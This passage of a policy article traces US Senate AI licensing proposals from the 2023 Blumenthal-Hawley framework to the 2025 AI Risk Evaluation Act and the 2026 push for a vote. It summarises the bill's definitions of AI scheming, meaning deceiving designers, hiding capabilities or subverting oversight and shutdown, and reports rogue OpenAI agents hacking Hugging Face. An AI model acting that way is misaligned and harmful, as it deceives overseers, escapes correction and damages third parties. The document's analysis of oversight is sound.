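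Ossoff raised the same difficulty when he asked whether the law should cover whichever models are the most powerful at a given moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith said a lot of people were still working on that. He thought regulating something like GPT-4 was relatively easy because there might be only one, two or ten such models, but that smaller models with a few dangerous skills would multiply. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) proposed thresholds that the regulator would adjust as training methods became more efficient, and a fast track for systems that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those used for fraud detection.

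Supporters of licensing often cited aviation as evidence that a regulator can do this job. Smith suggested combining industry standards, national regulation and international coordination, as civil aviation has done since the 1940s. Blumenthal said that after the Boeing 737 MAX crashed, airlines around the world looked to the United States to approve the redesign. The example is awkward because the Federal Aviation Administration had also certified the plane before the crashes. AI testing in 2023 also had very little engineering knowledge to draw on compared with the decades of it behind aircraft certification.

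Hartzog raised a different concern, telling the senators that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary but only "half measures", because industry turns them into box-checking without changing its business model. He said the same of transparency, bias reduction and ethical principles. He wanted rules on how companies design AI systems, duties of loyalty and care towards the people whose data they use, and bans on practices such as emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places.

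Hartzog's criticism fits the licensing part of the framework closely, since a company could satisfy it by maintaining the right programmes. The senators would license developers of facial recognition, whereas Hartzog had argued that the technology is too dangerous to permit at all. Blumenthal asked whether licensing and an oversight body would be sufficient. Smith called a licence "indispensable" in some high-risk scenarios but said it could not deal with everything. Hartzog praised the framework for using many tools at once. Blumenthal closed the hearing by promising full measures, but he did not take up the bans Hartzog had argued for.

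### The cost to competition

The usual economic objection, which Marcus raised in May, is that only big companies could afford to comply. Blumenthal shared the worry, and said at the same hearing that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger". Jones Day's *Senate Hearings Signal Bipartisan Drive for AI Regulation* (2023) listed likely burdens after that hearing, including independent testing and a potentially lengthy approval process. Smith's support for licensing did little to calm such fears, since Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and could easily afford to comply. He agreed, though, that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one.

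The framework addresses regulatory capture through conflict-of-interest rules, which could stop an official from favouring a future employer. These rules would not help a start-up that cannot pay for the tests, because even an honest agency can shut out small companies if its requirements are expensive. The remedy is a well-chosen threshold for when the requirements apply, but the senators had not supplied one.

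Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian-leaning campaign organisation, also objected on speech grounds in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, which responded to Altman's proposal, not to the framework. The group argued that an agency with power over licences can pressure companies to do what the government wants, and asked whether TUSK, a conservative search engine, would get a licence for its chatbot. The framework does not make a licence depend on a model's opinions, but "risk management" is a vague condition, and Congress would have to define it narrowly to keep a regulator from using it to judge opinions.

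Openly released models are the hardest case for licensing. A licence before release matters most for them because, as the senators had told Meta, nobody can take them back. But their developers would also find it harder to comply, since a volunteer project has no compliance department and often doesn't know who is using its work. No open-source developer testified at the hearing, where Dally said that most models would fit on a large USB drive and that people who could not create them in America would do so elsewhere. He therefore favoured regulating use and deployment. Smith said Microsoft was building safeguards into its data centres so that open models could run there safely, but these would not cover someone who runs a model on their own computer. When Ossoff asked how anyone could police that, Hartzog said that trying to track everything would take an unprecedented level of surveillance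 and still fail.

### Supporters and opponents

Safety groups were the most enthusiastic. The Center for AI Policy endorsed the plans for licensing, liability and export controls, but wanted stricter liability rules that would make developers pay when their models caused more than $100 million in damage, even without proof of negligence. In autumn 2023 Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* supported a tiered system similar to the senators', with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. The two groups wanted to fill the framework's largest gap by requiring developers to show that an advanced system was safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks before deploying it. They suggested modelling the regulator on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, even though that agency lets carmakers certify their own cars.

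Microsoft was almost as supportive. Its *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) quotes Smith's written testimony, in which he called the framework "a strong and positive step".

On the other side, DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) reported that Americans for Prosperity and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were concerned about licensing's effect on innovation and competition. Free-market groups have continued to object. In April 2026, the Free State Foundation (2026) listed licensing requirements among the possible problems in an AI bill from Marsha Blackburn.

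### The missed deadline and the Senate roadmap

Blumenthal told the September hearing that he hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. John Kennedy said the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and would more likely take "baby steps". The year ended without a licensing bill. The framework was still only a proposal in September 2024, when AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, copied it for its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

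One part of the framework, the Section 230 bill, reached the Senate floor on 13 December 2023, when Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). The bill also drew unusually broad opposition outside the Senate. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Americans for Prosperity and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress signed a letter arguing that it would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. The bill was the simplest part of the framework, so a proposal for a new federal regulator was unlikely to meet less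 resistance.

The Senate's leadership was also working on its own plan. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, began a series of closed forums on AI the day after the September hearing, with Altman, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk among the guests. Blumenthal called the two efforts complementary, but Hawley pointedly thanked Smith for answering questions in public. In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap for AI policy. It called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation. It also asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before a model's release, but it did not propose a licensing regime.

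## From licensing to compulsory federal testing

On 29 September 2025, sixteen months after the Senate roadmap, Hawley introduced a bill on testing AI models before their release, and Blumenthal co-sponsored it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a federal testing programme, but they would not need a licence.

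### What the bill would require

The Department of Energy would have 90 days from the bill's enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The bill does not explain the choice of department. A likely reason is that the bill calls for classified testing, and the department already has supercomputers and staff with security clearances at its laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

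The programme would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need the skills of sophisticated criminals or spies. They would try jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Independent third parties would also assess the models where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

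The bill applies to any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these systems would have to participate in the programme and give the department any materials it requested. These could include the system's code, training data, design details and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy of the model, so the department would be holding something that thieves and foreign governments want. The bill has no specific rules for protecting the weights.

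A developer that did not meet these two duties could not deploy the system, meaning it could not give anyone outside the company access to it. Publishing an open-source model would count as deployment, a case that the 2023 framework did not address. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A developer that refused to take part would be fined even if it never released its model. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

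The threshold would be hard to change. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which, like a bill, normally needs the president's signature. Altman had told Ossoff in 2023 that any such figure would need to change. Like the framework, the bill provides no money.

### Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence

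Unlike the 2023 framework, the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario". Any one of seven behaviours by an AI system qualifies, including acting contrary to its instructions, operating beyond the scope its operators intended, pursuing goals other than theirs, and subverting the means of overseeing it or shutting it down. Most require no harm, and operators need not have lost the ability to correct the system. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that replies in English after its operator told it to use French. Such breadth matters little if the only result is a line in a test report, but it would matter a lot if Congress later made the definition a ground for refusing a licence.

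The narrower term "scheming behavior" means behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, such as hiding what it can do or trying to subvert oversight. Adverse incidents also include a risk that foreign adversaries or terrorists will turn a system into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The reference to labor markets brings Blumenthal's oldest worry about AI into the bill, though it is hard to see how a red team could measure a model's effect on the labour market in a laboratory.

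The definition of artificial superintelligence covers systems that have all three of its required traits or could easily be modified to have them. Such a system can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, can "match or exceed" human performance across most kinds of mental task, and could alter itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control. Because a system only has to match human performance, the definition includes much of what researchers call artificial general intelligence, whereas superintelligence usually means something well beyond human ability.

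The department would have to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach that point or "pose existential threats to humanity". If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill does not nationalise anything or specify whether the government might take over a company, a model or a data centre. Still, the language is remarkable for a bill by a Missouri Republican and a former state attorney general known for consumer protection.

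It is unclear how much of the bill came from Blumenthal, because Hawley was the lead sponsor. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, Blumenthal spoke of "threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties" but did not mention superintelligence or loss of control. He also said the programme would give the public the information it needs. The bill does little to ensure this, because it sends the test reports to developers and the recommendations to Congress, and does not require the department to publish either.

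### A test with no pass mark

S. 2938 does not give the government the power to refuse permission, as a licensing regime would. If the department found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would put the finding in its report and recommend ways to contain the risk. The developer could still lawfully release the model the next day if it had taken part and supplied everything the department asked for.

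Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* said the bill would force developers to submit their models for government testing before they reach the market, which is close to the text. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* made the bill sound stricter than it is, reporting that systems would be "sidelined" until the developer had shown that its product complied with the programme. The bill requires the developer to comply, but it sets no standard for the product.

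A slow or hostile department might still be able to hold up a release for months without refusing it, at least until a court intervened. The bill does not define "participate" or set a deadline for finishing a test, so officials could argue that a company has not participated until the testers are done.

The senators had postponed licensing more than abandoned it. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, then update it every year. The plan would include recommendations on "licensing requirements", certification, monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and perhaps a new agency. The government would thus learn to test AI systems before deciding what to forbid, which partly answers the objection that reliable tests for the most dangerous abilities did not yet exist.

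The bill's drawback is delay. If it had become law on the day Hawley introduced it, the first plan would have been due on 24 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

The bill also leaves out most of the framework's other parts. It gives injured people no right to sue, does not change Section 230, and does not require labels on deepfakes. It defines incidents at length but does not require companies to report them.

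### Three systems under the two plans

Coverage under the framework depended on a model's sophistication and use, while coverage under the bill depends only on the amount of computation used to train it.

| System | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Covered, as a named example | Probably not covered |
| A facial-recognition system | Covered, as a high-risk use | Not covered |
| A leading general-purpose model in late 2026 | Covered | Almost certainly covered |

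OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold. GPT-4, which the senators used in 2023 as an example of a model that needs a licence, would therefore be exempt from compulsory testing in 2025. There is a case for exempting it, since by then people had used it for two years and newer models had overtaken it.

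Facial recognition falls short of the threshold by a much wider margin. If training takes 10¹¹ operations per image and uses a billion images, the total is 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the threshold. The danger of facial recognition comes from who uses it and on whom, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

Developers of the newest models rarely publish how much computation they used in training, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. A leading model of late 2026 very probably exceeds the threshold too. But a smaller model trained partly on a larger model's answers can outperform GPT-4 and still fall below it. The framework's vaguer term, "sophisticated", might have covered such a model.

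### Altman's reversal and the new administration

By 2025 Altman, who had proposed licensing at Blumenthal's first hearing, no longer supported it. On 8 May he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who had blocked the Section 230 bill. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval, as he believed the European Union had. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He still wanted federal rules, but light ones that would let companies move fast.

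Altman had reversed his position on the main question, whether releasing a model should require prior approval. The licensing system he proposed in 2023 would have required it, though he could say that Cruz had asked about a clumsier system.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers must report their safety tests. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, put innovation and the removal of barriers ahead of safety rules, as FedScoop noted. The senators may have lowered their aim because a bill that only collects evidence would require less of such a government than a new regulator would, though the press release doesn't give this reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours AI regulation, welcomed the bill. The Senate sent it to Cruz's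 committee.

Blumenthal also continued to pursue his older agenda. In July 2025 he and Hawley introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for using their personal data or copyrighted work to train AI without consent. In October they introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to children. A year later they asked Google how its AI tools affect pupils' learning and mental health, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026).

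### The demand for a vote

In June 2026 the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral to committee nine months earlier as the latest action. Events that summer gave the sponsors a new argument. Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, which the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* described as an attack by hundreds of rogue agents. In September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products might threaten human survival.

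Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote. They argued that swarms of rogue agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 15 September 2026).

The breach is good evidence that companies' own testing can fail, but weaker evidence that this bill would have prevented it. The deployment ban begins when a model leaves the developer's custody, so it would not stop a company from running a dangerous agent on its own computers. At a hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended compulsory evaluations by embedded testers during development and internal use, which would fill this gap. Blumenthal used the same hearing to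 urge support for S. 2938, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November elections. The next day Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever before sought rules that could bankrupt them. Both men made these statements before the letter became public, so they were responding to the general alarm rather than to S. 2938 in particular.

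Amodei said on 12 September that the industry must slow down, and Altman agreed the same day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Altman's tone had been very different in May 2025, though agreeing to slow down is not the same as supporting licences again. At the end of the month, Trump had AI executives sign safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Blumenthal's 2023 complaint about unenforceable commitments applies to these too.

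The bill also faced competing proposals. Kennedy wanted every developer to build in a shutdown mechanism, and Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed to ban superintelligence and create a federal AI agency. A draft by Senate negotiators came closer to licensing than S. 2938 does. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Senators of both parties expected no vote on any of these measures. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

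### After the November elections

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and that the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends. In early December, S. 2938 was on course to lapse, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under a new number.

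Blumenthal is set to chair the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, according to PBS News' *Sen. Blumenthal says federal prosecutor attempting to investigate him* (2026). The subcommittee's chair only has to notify the senior member of the other party before issuing a subpoena, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. Most Senate committees need that member's agreement or a vote. Blumenthal could therefore compel OpenAI to answer the questions he sent Altman in September.

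Blumenthal has many other targets. On 5 November he warned cryptocurrency firms, the Department of Homeland Security and donors to Trump's White House ballroom, including technology companies, to produce records by 4 January, according to his office's *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption, Immigration Abuses* (2026).

The subcommittee investigates but does not write laws, so a new version of the testing bill would probably go back to the Commerce Committee. Cruz will no longer run it, but its top Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, has her own plan, a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks that she published in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Other Democrats want something similar to Blumenthal's programme. In a letter published on 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the next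 majority leader to support outside evaluation of AI models and consider a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). By 4 December Democrats were arguing that the speed of AI development made action necessary, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

The bill's supporters will need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The law firm K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) counted at least 54 Democratic seats, and Hickenlooper thought there might be 56, so between four and six Republicans would have to join them. Hawley is an obvious first candidate, but most of his Republican colleagues at the September hearing talked about competing with China. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including at least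 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.
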